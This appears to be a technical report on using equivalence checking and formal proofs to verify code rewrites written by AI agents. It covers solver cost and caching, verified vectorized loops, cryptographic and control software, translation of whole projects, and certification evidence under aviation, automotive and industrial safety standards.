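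The ten-minute limit is probably too short for this purpose. An extra hour of solving costs about a cent and an AI proof costs $2.91, so the hour pays for itself if it settles one function in 300. The gains shrink as the limit grows, because the hardest queries may take years.

People also have to approve new preconditions. At three minutes each, approving 500 a day would take 25 hours. Most changes should therefore use a standard requirement, such as identical results on every input, so that people review only the exceptions.

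Theorem's *lf-lean* project shows how much effort a standard requirement can save. It translated a textbook of formal proofs from Rocq to Lean. For each piece of source code, a program generated the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, so people did not have to write the specifications. Theorem reports that translating all 1,276 statements took about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The textbook's statements are already formal, which makes them much easier to translate than control software.

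### Small changes and cached results

A check takes the least computation when it doesn't need a solver. Renaming a variable, for example, usually leaves the compiled code unchanged. If the same compiler with the same options produces identical machine code from both versions, there is no difference for a solver to find.

For other edits, small changes take less time to check than large ones. If solving time doubled with each edit in a query, a query with ten edits would take 1,024 times as long as one with none, while ten queries with one edit each would take 20 times as long in total. Real solving times don't grow this regularly, but splitting a change often saves more time the larger the change is. Berger and colleagues expect a similar benefit from better ways of matching points in two versions of a function, which would let Alive2 divide the function into many small pieces.

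Checking one function at a time also avoids repeated work. If 30 functions call the same helper, the team can check the helper once and use a placeholder for it in the callers. Compilers often copy a helper's body into each caller (*inlining*), which makes the checker process the same code 30 times. Berger and colleagues report that arm-tv still can't reliably validate large functions created by heavy inlining. A team can turn inlining off for the source-level check, but the installed binary may still contain the large functions.

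A *cache* stores each verdict so that the team doesn't pay for it twice. If an agent submits the same edit again, or a build server repeats yesterday's checks, the stored verdict is enough. To be safe, the cache should return a verdict only if everything that could affect it is the same:

- the old and new code, including any types and constants they use
- the precondition and the list of observables
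- what the check assumed about called functions
- the loop limit and other settings
- the versions of the compiler, checker and solver

If the cache leaves out one of these, it can return a verdict that is no longer correct. Suppose a proof depends on a called function never returning a negative number, and an agent later changes that function so that it can. The caller's code has not changed, so a cache keyed only on that code would still return *proved*.

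Timeouts are worth storing too, so that the same check doesn't run for ten minutes and fail every night, but the team should retry them after upgrading the solver. If someone finds a soundness bug in a solver, the team has to discard every proof that depended on the affected version, except those with a certificate that an independent checker has accepted. The agent must not be able to write to the cache, since a false entry would get an incorrect change accepted just as a false proof would.

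### What a later edit does to a proof

An equivalence proof about two fixed versions stays valid when the code changes again. If a team has proved version B equivalent to version A, and an agent then writes version C, the team only has to compare C with B. A proof that a program never crashes applies only to that program, so when the program changes, someone has to repair the proof or write a new one. Proofs about machine code are especially likely to need repair, because a small edit to the source can change which registers the compiled code uses and where its instructions lie in memory.

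An edit elsewhere in the codebase can still make an equivalence proof's precondition false, so the team should link each precondition to the code that guarantees it and review the precondition whenever that code changes.

Solver-based proofs can also fail after a trivial edit. A solver uses rules of thumb to choose where to search, so a small change can redirect the search and turn a quick success into a timeout. Lean (2026), a presentation by the project behind the proof assistant, describes proofs of whole programs with Z3 as "too brittle" because minor code edits broke them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proof with proof guided by a person. Equivalence checks are less exposed to this problem because each query covers only one changed function, but a team should still expect some functions that previously passed to time out after a small edit.

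A proof in Lean or Rocq records its steps, so the kernel can recheck it without searching. After an edit, the steps that refer to the changed code may fail, but lemmas about other parts usually still hold. An agent can start from the old proof and repair what broke. For a loop, the obvious relation to try first is the one that worked for the previous version.

Lemmas about things that many programs share are the most worth keeping. In R2C2, three of the four links in each proof are the same for every translation. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program, including the parts of the standard C library (glibc) in its binary. Zellic and V12 want to build a reusable framework for such proofs, combining AI models with expert guidance. Formal descriptions of a processor's instructions can also be reused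 across programs. Tolmach and Klaus say that a formal model of a program can be useful before anyone has finished a proof, because a team can run it as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests.

### Cheaper models and the rest of the bill

AI models are getting cheaper quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. If the average AI proof became 40% cheaper, the 200 proofs in the example would cost $349 instead of $582. The $233 saved is slightly more than one engineer's review costs.

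Solver costs may not fall at the same rate, because solvers run on ordinary processors and progress depends largely on finding better ways to formulate the problem. Berger and colleagues often made the memory part of their formulas ten times smaller, yet timeouts on the SPEC functions fell only from 43% to 40%. Cheaper models don't reduce what an engineer's hour costs, although better provers would leave fewer functions to review.

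Better models also produce more code to check. Anthropic reports that one early tester used Opus 5.5 to complete a 680,000-line migration in less than a day. If those lines made up 34,000 functions of 20 lines each, and the rates in the example applied, 1,360 of them would need an engineer's attention. At two hours each, that would take one person 2,720 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

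## Which rewriting tasks can be checked today

The kind of rewrite largely determines whether a checker can establish if the new code is equivalent to the old. The table sorts common tasks by the strongest check that researchers or companies have shown to work on them.

| Strongest check shown | Rewriting tasks | What the result still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic proof | Edits that leave the compiled code identical; short integer calculations without loops; small Linux kernel extensions moved from C to Rust; branch-free cryptographic arithmetic | The precondition and the model of the instructions |
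| Proof with help from a person or an AI | Short C programs translated to Rust; hand-optimized assembly compared with a simpler version; a C calculation turned into a circuit | Someone finding the proof, which can take minutes or months |
| Bounded check | Array loops that an AI has rewritten to process several elements at once | The loop limit and assumptions about the arrays |
| Testing only | Whole projects moved to another language; code with threads; rewrites of Python programs | Which inputs the tests happen to try |

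A task can move between rows. For example, an array loop can get a full proof instead of a bounded check if it always handles the same small number of elements. A team can also move parts of a large translation out of the last row by splitting it into functions that a checker can handle.

### What makes a rewrite checkable

Small functions with few pointers and fixed loop bounds are the easiest to check, for the reasons given earlier.

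Equivalence is easier to check when the interface stays the same. If the old and new functions take the same arguments and return the same type of result, "equal outputs for equal inputs" needs no further explanation. But if an agent replaces a pointer and a length with a Rust slice, which holds both, someone first has to state which slices correspond to which pointer and length pairs.

Finally, a proof needs a precise definition of both languages. Researchers have written such definitions for C, LLVM IR and several processors, but Python has none. Andrews and Zhang (2026) note in *Formalizing CPython* that "Python" in practice means whatever CPython, the standard interpreter, does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and tested each translation against the interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second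 agent has accepted 4,071 functions so far, and the project covers about 16% of CPython. Proofs about Python programs could eventually build on this work, but the match between the Lean translations and the interpreter has been tested, not proved.

### Loops that handle eight elements at once

Many processors can load eight 32-bit numbers together and add or multiply them with one instruction. Compilers try to *vectorize* loops, meaning to rewrite them to use such instructions, but they give up when they can't rule out that one iteration interferes with another. A loop of this form defeated GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler:

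```c
for (int k = 0; k < len - 1; k++) {
    x[k] = x[k] * p[k];
    y[k] = y[k] + x[k + 1] * q[k];
}
```

The second assignment reads an element of `x` that the next iteration will change. A vectorized version is correct if it reads the old values first, and GPT-4 wrote one that does. It ran about twice as fast as the output of Intel's compiler and eight times as fast as GCC's.

Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, asked GPT-4 to vectorize 149 loops from a standard test suite for compilers, with up to 100 attempts at each. They ran the old and new code on random arrays and compared the outputs. For 125 loops, at least one attempt passed. They then passed these to Alive2, and tried two further methods on the loops that it could not settle:

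| Stage | Loops | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 alone | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2, with the old loop unrolled in C first | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Alive2, one array position at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Total | 149 | 57 | 61 | 31 |

Alive2 found faults in 37 of the 125 loops that had passed the tests (30%), raising the total shown to be wrong from 24 to 61. Dristi and Dwyer's counts imply a far lower share, one in fourteen. The procedure may partly explain the difference, since making up to 100 attempts and keeping one that passes favours code that passes by luck.

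Unrolling the old loop in C helped because the check assumed that the number of iterations was a multiple of eight. The unrolled loop can therefore test whether it has finished once every eight elements, which leaves the solver fewer branches to check. The last method works only when each element depends solely on elements at the same position in other arrays, and just five loops met this condition.

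In one loop whose rewrite was refuted, the original reads from array `c` only when the matching element of `b` is zero or negative. GPT-4's version reads eight elements of `c` every time and discards the unneeded ones. If `c` is shorter than the other arrays, the new code may read past its end, although the old code never did. Random tests on arrays of equal length can't reveal this. A team that knows `c` is always long enough could add that as a precondition and repeat the check.

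The 57 proofs are also limited, because they cover only one block of eight elements and assume that the arrays don't overlap and that their lengths fit whole blocks. Another loop in the suite multiplies the elements of an array by 2, 4, 6 and so on. GPT-4's first version multiplied each of the first eight elements by 2. After the tests exposed the error, it wrote a version that starts with the even multipliers 2 to 16 and adds 16 to each for the next block. Alive2 proved this version equivalent, but the code that Taneja and colleagues print has no step for leftover elements, so given ten elements it processes only the first eight.

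Checking a single block can also miss errors. If GPT-4 had added 14 to the multipliers instead of 16, the first eight results would still have been right, so the check would have passed, but every later result would have been wrong. A test on a longer array would catch this, so a team that relies on a bounded check should still run its tests.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4, and we can infer little about them from the 30% figure. Some methods remove the loop limit, including Churchill and colleagues' tool for vectorized loops and R2C2's AI-written proofs.

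### Fast cryptographic code

Cryptographic arithmetic is heavily optimized but comparatively easy to check. The routines are short, and for security reasons their branches and memory addresses usually don't depend on the data.

Amazon's s2n-bignum library contains 615 arithmetic routines written in assembly for ARM and x86 processors, and Amazon Web Services uses it to encrypt network connections. The fastest routines are hard to verify because programmers reordered and combined instructions for speed, so the library also contains slower versions that are easier to verify. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to prove that a slow version is correct and then that the fast one gives the same results.

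For a single program, each theorem has three parts: what must hold before the code runs, what will hold afterwards, and which registers and memory the code may change. The third part rules out a routine that returns the right number but overwrites something else. The new logic extends these theorems to pairs of programs. A person guides each proof in the HOL Light proof assistant. Mazzucato and colleagues chose to give up automation so that the method could handle all the features of real machine code.

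Processors leave some results undefined. After an x86 multiplication, a status bit called the sign flag may be either 0 or 1. Mazzucato and colleagues give an example in which a program squares *x*, copies this flag into a register and multiplies it by the square, so the result is either 0 or *x*². An equivalence proof has to allow for both results, but tests on one processor might produce only one of them.

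In a second example, two routines compare a secret key with other data. One stops at the first mismatch, so an attacker can work out the key piece by piece by timing it. The other always reads everything. The routines are equivalent, but only the latter is safe to use, so Mazzucato and colleagues prove constant running time separately, using the same logic.

The library's existing proofs, which cover one program at a time, run to 860,000 lines, or about 1,400 per routine. Equivalence proofs let a team reuse that work. *Proving Faster Implementations Faster* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) proves one implementation correct, then uses equivalence checking to extend the proof to versions with other optimizations or for other processors. The paper applies this method to ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, and produces the first verified version about as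 fast as the best unverified one on x86-64 processors.

Equivalence checking can be fully automatic for the simplest routines. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues) optimizes code by trial and error. The program starts with a correct assembly routine, then replaces an instruction or reorders two operations. It times both versions on the actual processor, keeps the faster one and repeats.

Nobody has to trust this random search, because a separate checker compares the finished assembly with the original program. The checker symbolically executes both and records each output as an expression. It then rewrites the expressions into a standard form, in which `a + b` and `b + a` look the same, and accepts the assembly if the outputs match. Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker correct in Coq, so it is a verified validator in Leroy's sense. They expect it to work with other ways of optimizing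 code, which could include an AI agent.

On eight AMD and Intel processors, the checked code ran on average 1.42 times as fast as GCC's output and 1.19 times as fast as Clang's. The routines contain hundreds of instructions but no branches, and they access memory only at fixed positions, so the checker doesn't need to handle pointers that might be equal. Few control routines are this simple, although the arithmetic inside a filter or a unit conversion may be.

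Kuepper and colleagues also optimized code from the Bitcoin library libsecp256k1, and the result was 5% faster than the library's hand-written assembly. The checker lacked some features needed to verify this code, so they did not use it there.

AI can now write much of this kind of proof. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models. It covers every algorithm that a widely used Python cryptography package needs, on six families of processors. For each routine, a Lean proof shows that the assembly matches a specification of the algorithm and runs in constant time.

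### Harmonic's faster big-number routine

Verified Garbage compares code with a specification instead of with older code. A result from the AI startup Harmonic shows the conditions under which this also proves that two versions are equivalent.

In October 2026 Harmonic extended its proof-writing system, Aristotle, to C programs and to Verilog, a language for designing circuits. According to the product page, a conventional compiler translates the code into Lean, an AI searches for a proof, and Lean's kernel checks it. The system marks each property as proved, refuted with a counterexample that the user can run, or unresolved.

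Harmonic tried this on LibTomMath, a C library for numbers too large for a processor's registers. The programming language Tcl and the remote-login program Dropbear use it. *ИИ научился математически доказывать, что код рабочий. Осталось убедить в этом компьютер* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Aristotle fixed three bugs and made modular exponentiation 31–38% faster in Harmonic's own tests. Modular exponentiation raises a number to a power and keeps the remainder after a division.

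Harmonic describes the faster code as "proved against the same spec", while Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes it as proved equivalent to the original. These mean the same thing only if both versions meet the specification and the specification determines the result for each input. "Return the remainder of *a* to the power *b* divided by *m*" allows only one answer for each input, so any two routines that meet it agree. Another property on Harmonic's page, that a server's response is never longer than the request, allows many different responses, so two servers can both meet it without being equivalent.

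A specification that covers only the remainder may also leave out behavior that other code depends on, such as which error the function reports for a divisor of zero or what it does when memory runs out. Before relying on such a proof as an equivalence check, a team should compare the specification with its own list of observables.

Because Aristotle also fixed bugs, an equivalence check may need to compare the faster version with the repaired code instead of the original.

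### Control code

The closest example to control software also involves Aristotle. DIII-D is a fusion research facility in San Diego, where computers have to control a very hot gas in real time. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) summarizes an account by researchers affiliated with General Atomics, who gave Aristotle a research paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours, Aristotle wrote a calculation in C and a matching Verilog design for faster hardware, and proved that the two give the same result bit for bit.

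The proof shows that new C code is equivalent to a new circuit written in a very different language, a result that would have been hard to get so quickly a few years ago. Aristotle wrote both versions. Mitchell Clark of DIII-D says that it reproduced an algorithm from the facility's control system, but the proof covers only the new C code and the new circuit. A team replacing software already in service would also need to prove that the new C code matches the old.

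Other control software runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and conveyor belts. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Junior, 2026) checked 123 real PLC programs for overflow on small controllers with 16-bit arithmetic. When the checker allowed any input, it raised false alarms on 54 programs and found no real faults. Junior then limited each input to values the hardware can produce, based on the board makers' software, and all 54 false alarms disappeared.

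The study checked single programs for errors, but equivalence checks need the same information. Suppose an agent replaces `raw * 25 / 100` with `raw / 4` on a 16-bit controller where overflow wraps around. For a reading of 2000, the multiplication gives 50,000, which wraps to −15,536, so the old code returns −155 and the new code returns 500. A 10-bit converter never produces a reading above 1023, and the two versions agree up to that limit. A team that generates such limits from a description of the board doesn't have to write a precondition by hand for each change.

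C code that a tool generates from a control diagram is another good candidate for checking, because the tool produces the same structure every time. Pnueli and his colleagues relied on this regularity in 1998. An agent that edits the generated C directly destroys the regularity, so it is usually better for the agent to change the diagram and regenerate the code.

### Whole projects

Refactoring a large C project is easier to check than translating it, because most functions barely change. DiffKemp, an open-source tool designed mainly for the Linux kernel, compiles two versions of a project to LLVM IR and compares their functions instruction by instruction. It recognizes common harmless edits, such as moving code into a new function. This is much faster than running a solver on every function, but DiffKemp can report harmless edits it doesn't recognize as differences. A team could run DiffKemp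 first and use a solver only on the functions it flags.

Teams that translate whole projects have mostly relied on tests. *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, University of Bristol and Amazon, 2025) translates eight projects from Go to Rust, the largest with 9,700 lines and 780 functions. Its tool, Oxidizer, runs the project's own tests and records each function's inputs and outputs. It then translates the project piece by piece, starting with pieces that depend on no others, and checks each translated function against the recorded values.

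Oxidizer also checks data types before it checks results. In one example, a Go function tests whether a list exists before searching it for a special number. An incorrect translation used a Rust type that can't represent a missing list, and the model replaced the test with a check that no element is zero. If the special number is 7 and the list contains 0 and 7, the Go version returns true but the Rust version returns false. Oxidizer detects the problem as soon as the model translates the list's type, before other code depends on it.

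On average, 73% of the translated functions matched their recorded values, ranging from 63% to 86% across projects. Zhang and colleagues call this input-output equivalence, but it covers only the inputs the original tests produced, so the verdict on those functions is still *unknown*.

Sartakov, of Huawei, used smaller steps to translate iodine, a program of about 12,500 lines of C that carries internet traffic inside requests for website addresses (*From C to Idiomatic Rust*, 2026). A conventional tool called c2rust first turned the C code into Rust with the same structure and unsafe pointers. An agent then rewrote one function at a time in normal Rust style.

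Each of the 168 rewritten functions had to compile and meet style and safety rules. The whole program then had to carry real traffic for at least 30 seconds, complete a download and pass a test of its message format. If the program failed, the system ran the old and new functions on the same inputs, recorded where they diverged and returned the evidence to the model. The agent made 37 shared variables safe in the same way. The project took a developer 37 hours over four days.

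The tests caught several faults that the compiler had missed:

- A version that changed three locks at once connected normally but transferred no data, because the program was waiting forever for a lock.
- One function left out the zero that marks the end of a string.
- The two ends of the connection disagreed about a command for choosing an encoding.
- Website names containing unusual bytes caused timeouts.

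Working in small steps made these faults easy to locate, and the agent could always return to the last working version. But 30 seconds of normal traffic may not include any damaged messages, so a change in how the program handles them could go unnoticed. Sartakov proposes adding symbolic execution or automatic test generation.

The project's structure would also suit equivalence checking. While some callers still used C-style pointers, Sartakov added small wrappers that accept a pointer, convert it to a slice, call the new function and write back the result. The wrapped function has the same interface as the old one, so a team could compile both to LLVM IR and compare them, at least for functions that don't involve locks or network traffic.

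The Rust version may also stop where the C version would have continued, for example when an index is out of range. Refinement allows this, and for a network tool it is usually an improvement. But a controller that halts may leave a valve open, so the team has to decide what should happen after such an error.

A proof may not be worth the trouble even when it is possible. Fonseca quotes the developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, who keep a verified model in Lean and a separate Rust program for everyday use. They considered writing the everyday version in Lean as well, so they could prove the two equivalent instead of just testing them. They saw serious drawbacks, including few available developers, missing libraries and the difficulty of debugging the C code Lean generates.

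Turning existing tests into theorems may be another way to prove properties of large programs. According to Fonseca, the properties that Anthropic and Theorem proved for open-source libraries include equivalence to reference implementations.

### Changes that are meant to alter behaviour

An equivalence check can't show whether a bug fix is correct, because a successful fix makes the new code behave differently from the old. The same is true of a new feature, or of a change that makes a function return its result in different units. Some optimizations also change results slightly on purpose, for instance by adding floating-point numbers in a faster order. In all these cases, the checker will report a difference but can't determine whether it was intended.

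Agents often combine such changes with refactoring. Suppose a team asks an agent to make a tank's high-level alarm also sound when the sensor's wire breaks. The sensor never reads 0 while it is working, so a reading of 0 means a broken wire. The agent tidies the function first and then adds the new condition:

```c
// Version A: in service
int alarm(uint16_t level, uint16_t limit) {
    int on;
    if (level > limit) on = 1;
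    else on = 0;
    return on;
}

// Version B: tidied, same behaviour
int alarm(uint16_t level, uint16_t limit) {
    return level > limit;
}

// Version C: also reports a broken wire
int alarm(uint16_t level, uint16_t limit) {
    return level == 0 || level > limit;
}
```

If the agent submits only version C, the solver reports that it differs from A when `level` is 0. The reviewer expects this difference and may approve the change. But a solver normally returns one counterexample at a time. If the agent had also mistakenly written `>=` instead of `>`, the solver could still return only the expected difference, and nobody would notice the mistake.

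Splitting the change avoids this. The team runs three checks:

1. A and B agree on every input.
2. B and C agree whenever `level` is not 0.
3. C returns 1 whenever `level` is 0.

The first check covers the refactoring, however large it is. The second proves that the new feature does not affect other readings. This check would fail with the mistaken `>=`, for example when the level and the limit are both 500. The third covers the new requirement, which a solver can prove without the old code. A person then has to review only one changed line and decide whether sounding the alarm is the right response to a broken wire.

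The condition in the second check has the same form as a precondition, but a precondition normally excludes inputs that can't occur. This condition excludes a reading of 0, which can occur and is the reason for the change. The team should record the two kinds of condition separately, so that nobody later takes this one as evidence that the sensor never reads 0.

The same method works for other mixed changes, with some variations:

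| Intended change | How to separate it | What the equivalence check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Fix the old code first, then refactor the fixed version | The refactoring on every input, and the fix on inputs that the bug did not affect |
| New feature | Put the feature behind a setting | All behaviour with the setting off |
| New interface | Write a wrapper that converts between the old and new forms | The old function against the wrapped new one |
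| Slightly different numbers | State the largest acceptable difference | Whether any result differs by more than that |

Fixing a bug first lets the team install the fix without waiting for the refactoring. For a new interface, the wrapper shows that the function still computes the right result, but the team also has to check every caller. If a function that returned degrees Celsius now returns Fahrenheit, the compiler won't flag a caller that still expects Celsius, because both are ordinary numbers.

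Sometimes nobody can state briefly which inputs a change should affect. For example, if an agent replaces an on-off thermostat with one that predicts the temperature, the heater may behave differently in almost every situation. Comparing the new code with the old then reveals very little about whether the new code is safe. The team has to treat it as new software, with its own requirements and tests. They can use equivalence checking again once that version is in service and an agent starts to refactor it.

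## Using the check as certification evidence

A team that builds software for aircraft, cars or industrial equipment usually has to convince a certifier or an independent assessor that the software is safe. The main software standards are DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industrial systems. All three are older than AI coding agents, but they have rules for tools such as compilers and code generators. A team that verifies a tool's output in some other way generally needs less evidence about the tool itself.

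These standards are not free to read, though regulators and industry groups publish guidance on them. Applying the rules to an agent and an equivalence checker requires interpretation, and a certifier may interpret them differently.

### Which tools need qualification in aviation

DO-178C sets objectives for developing and verifying airborne software. Level A applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level D to software whose failure would have only minor effects. A companion standard, DO-330, covers *tool qualification*, the process by which a team gets certification credit for using a tool on a particular system.

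The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains when this is necessary. The forum is a user group of the two organisations that publish DO-178C, and its papers are informational, not official guidance. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. Three criteria then determine the tool qualification level (TQL), as LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a vendor of testing tools, sets out:

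| Criterion | What could go wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool inserts an error, because its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | The tool misses an error, and the team also uses its result to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | The tool misses an error, and the team makes no such wider use of its result | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

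TQL-1 is the strictest level, with 76 objectives, while TQL-5 has 14. At TQL-5, the team treats the tool as a black box and needs no records of how its developers built it.

An agent that rewrites source code meets criterion 1, so on Level A software it would need TQL-1 if nobody verified its changes. Companies develop conventional code generators to DO-330. *Ada on Board* (2017), a press release from AdaCore, which sells compilers and verification tools, describes one that Thales built for Level B software. A language model is a much worse candidate for qualification because its behaviour comes from training, not from detailed requirements that a team can trace and test.

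According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool that could insert errors needs no qualification if the team verifies its output independently of the tool. Aerospace projects already use unqualified compilers, for example, because they test the compiled application. The same exemption could plausibly apply to an AI agent if the team verifies its changes independently.

However, an equivalence proof alone does not fully verify the new code under DO-178C, because the standard's objectives compare code with its requirements, not with an earlier version. The team therefore needs both existing evidence that the old code meets its requirements and the proof that the new code behaves the same way. This argument covers only behaviour, so the team must separately check that the new code follows the project's coding standard and traces to its requirements.

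### Does the checker need qualification?

If the team relies on a proof in order to accept the agent's work, the certifier may ask why it trusts the checker. An equivalence checker cannot insert an error into the software, but it can miss one. How much evidence the team needs depends on what work it skips because of the proof. The following is an interpretation of the three criteria:

| How the team uses the proof | Likely treatment of the checker |
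|---|---|
| As an extra safeguard, with all the usual reviews and tests | No qualification |
| In place of a manual analysis of whether behaviour changed | Criterion 3, so TQL-5 |
| To justify skipping other work, such as tests of the function's callers | Criterion 2, so TQL-4 at Levels A and B, and TQL-5 at C and D |

Using the check as an extra safeguard is the easiest way to start. It catches wrong changes before they reach the expensive tests. Before asking for any certification credit, the team also learns how often the checker gives a verdict on their code.

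Moving from TQL-5 to TQL-4 is a large step because the team also needs evidence about the tool's development, including detailed requirements and tests against them. An open-source checker such as Alive2 is unlikely to come with these records. The Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that at TQL-1 to TQL-4, any tool used to build or verify the checker also needs qualification, unless someone verifies its output. If AI agents wrote part of the checker, as in Philipp's project, this rule would apply to those agents.

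Proof certificates could reduce the qualification work, because the team can argue that it needs to qualify only the small program that checks them, not the solver. This idea is not new to certifiers, since DO-330 includes a frequently asked question about using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The same argument would apply to an AI that writes proofs in Rocq or Lean, because the kernel checks the proofs. It would not apply to the program that translates code into formulas, because a mistake in the translation can leave a difference out of the formulas, and neither the solver nor the certificate checker would then detect it.

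According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the certification plan should explain how the team ensures that the tool is deterministic, even at TQL-5. A solver with a ten-minute limit may find a proof on a fast computer and time out on a slow one. The team can fix the solver's random seed and limit the number of steps instead of the time, so that anyone who repeats the check gets the same result.

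### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, accepts an analysis as evidence only if the method is *sound*, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not. The team must justify the claim of soundness, and must state and justify the analysis's assumptions. A check that covers 16 loop iterations therefore counts only if the loop can never run more than 16 times. Alive2 assumes that a called function leaves the caller's local variables alone, so the team would need evidence that this is true for every call the assumption affects.

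Under these conditions, a proof can replace:

- Reviews and analyses of requirements, design or source code, for the properties it covers.
- Some tests of the compiled program against its requirements. If the proof is about source code, the team must also show that compilation preserves the property.
- Measurements of how much of the code the tests exercise (*structural coverage*), for parts that the team verifies only by proof. The team then has to show by other means that the proofs cover every requirement in full, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unneeded code.

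A proof cannot replace all testing on the target hardware, because a mathematical model of a processor may differ from the real one. Dropping tests can also undermine the case for using an unqualified compiler, which is acceptable only because tests verify its output.

DO-333 has no specific objective for proving two versions of a program equivalent. A team that wants credit for such a proof should agree on its argument with the certifier at the start. The FAA, the US regulator, recommends in its circular on these standards, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), that the certification plan state which objectives apply to which components and how the planned work will satisfy them. The circular describes one acceptable way of showing compliance, and a manufacturer may propose another.

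The circular also lets a team that modifies code approved under the previous standard, DO-178B, normally keep its existing processes. But if the team will use formal methods, it can keep those processes only if the FAA has already accepted the methods as part of them on an earlier certified project. Otherwise the team has to update all its processes to DO-178C and DO-330. For a small refactoring of an old system, that could cost far more than the proof saves.

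### Cars and industrial equipment

DO-330 can apply outside aviation. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that each industry may define its own criteria for choosing a tool qualification level. But ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 have their own systems.

Under ISO 26262, the team asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If so, the team rates its confidence that other steps would prevent or catch the tool's mistake. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), which requires no qualification. Medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything lower gives TCL3. For TCL2 and TCL3, the recommended qualification methods depend on how dangerous a failure would be. At the strictest safety level, the preferred methods are validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

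A team that proves every agent-made change equivalent and reruns its tests could reasonably claim TCL1 for the agent. The checker is harder to classify because later tests might not catch what it misses. In Dristi and Dwyer's study, more than a fifth of the faulty refactorings passed every test. A second, unrelated solver or an independently checked certificate would be a stronger reason for high confidence than later tests.

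IEC 61508 classifies a tool by what it does. The classes in its 2010 edition are:

- **T1:** the tool's output does not contribute to the running program, as with a text editor.
- **T2:** the tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss an error but not create one.
- **T3:** the tool's output can end up in the running program, as with a compiler.

By this definition an agent is T3, and checking its output does not change that. A T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification, which nobody can supply for a language model in any useful detail. If this evidence is missing, the standard requires effective measures to control failures the tool might cause. A team could present equivalence checking as such a measure, although an assessor might want others as well. The equivalence checker is T2, so the team has to assess how far it relies on the checker and how the checker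 could fail, but does not need the same evidence of conformance.

| | AI agent | Equivalence checker | Effect of verifying the agent's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Criterion 1 | None, criterion 3 or criterion 2, depending on use | Removes the need to qualify the agent |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 to TCL3 | TCL1 to TCL3 | Can reduce the agent to TCL1 |
| IEC 61508 | T3 | T2 | Leaves the class unchanged, but helps control the agent's errors |

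These placements are also interpretations. One tool can be used in several industries. In 2020, for example, AdaCore announced that three of its tools had been qualified under both ISO 26262 and IEC 61508.

### An evidence package for one refactoring

Suppose the sensor-averaging function from earlier runs in a Level B aircraft system. An agent has replaced `(a + b) / 2` with `(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)`, and the solver has proved the two equivalent for 12-bit readings. The evidence package might contain the following:

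| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Change | Exact old and new source files, the reason for the change, and the agent and model that wrote it |
| Relation | The return values are equal, and neither version writes to memory, calls other code or loops |
| Precondition | Both readings are at most 4095 |
| Source of the precondition | The requirement that the sensor driver reject larger values, with the driver's test results |
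| Tools | Versions and settings of the compiler, the translator into formulas, the solver and the certificate checker |
| Result | The query, the solver's answer of `unsat`, its log, and the certificate with the checker's verdict on it |
| Test of the check | The agent's first attempt, `a + (b - a) / 2`, which the checker refutes with the readings 3 and 0 |
| Approval | The people who reviewed the precondition and the relation |

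The FAA's circular also calls for a *change impact analysis* when a team modifies approved software. The team works out what the change affects and what to verify again. The proof is good evidence that the change does not alter the values callers receive, as long as the precondition holds. If the team uses the proof to skip the callers' tests, the checker probably falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4.

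The team still has to repeat several activities on the new code:

**Requirements tracing.** If the detailed requirement is to return the average rounded down, the new code meets it. If the requirement is to add the readings and divide by two, the new code gives the right answer by a method the requirement does not describe, so the team has to revise the requirement and review it.

Neither version has branches, so the existing tests should cover the new line, but the team has to measure coverage again. A refactoring that adds branches could need new tests even if the new code is equivalent to the old.

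**Robustness tests.** DO-178C requires tests with abnormal inputs, which the precondition may exclude. In the earlier example of a disconnected sensor, the two versions return different averages, so a test that expects the old result will fail even though the proof is valid. The team cannot dismiss the failure by citing the proof and has to decide what the function should do.

**Timing and stack use.** The new expression uses more operations, so the team has to repeat the worst-case analysis on the compiled program.

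**Tests on the target.** These check the compiler's output and the real hardware, neither of which the source-level proof covers.

Assembling all this for a one-line function takes longer than reviewing the change by hand. It makes more sense for hundreds of changes, which can share the description of the tools, the argument for relying on them and a standard relation. Each change then needs only its own code, result and any unusual precondition.

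### What authorities have said about AI-written code

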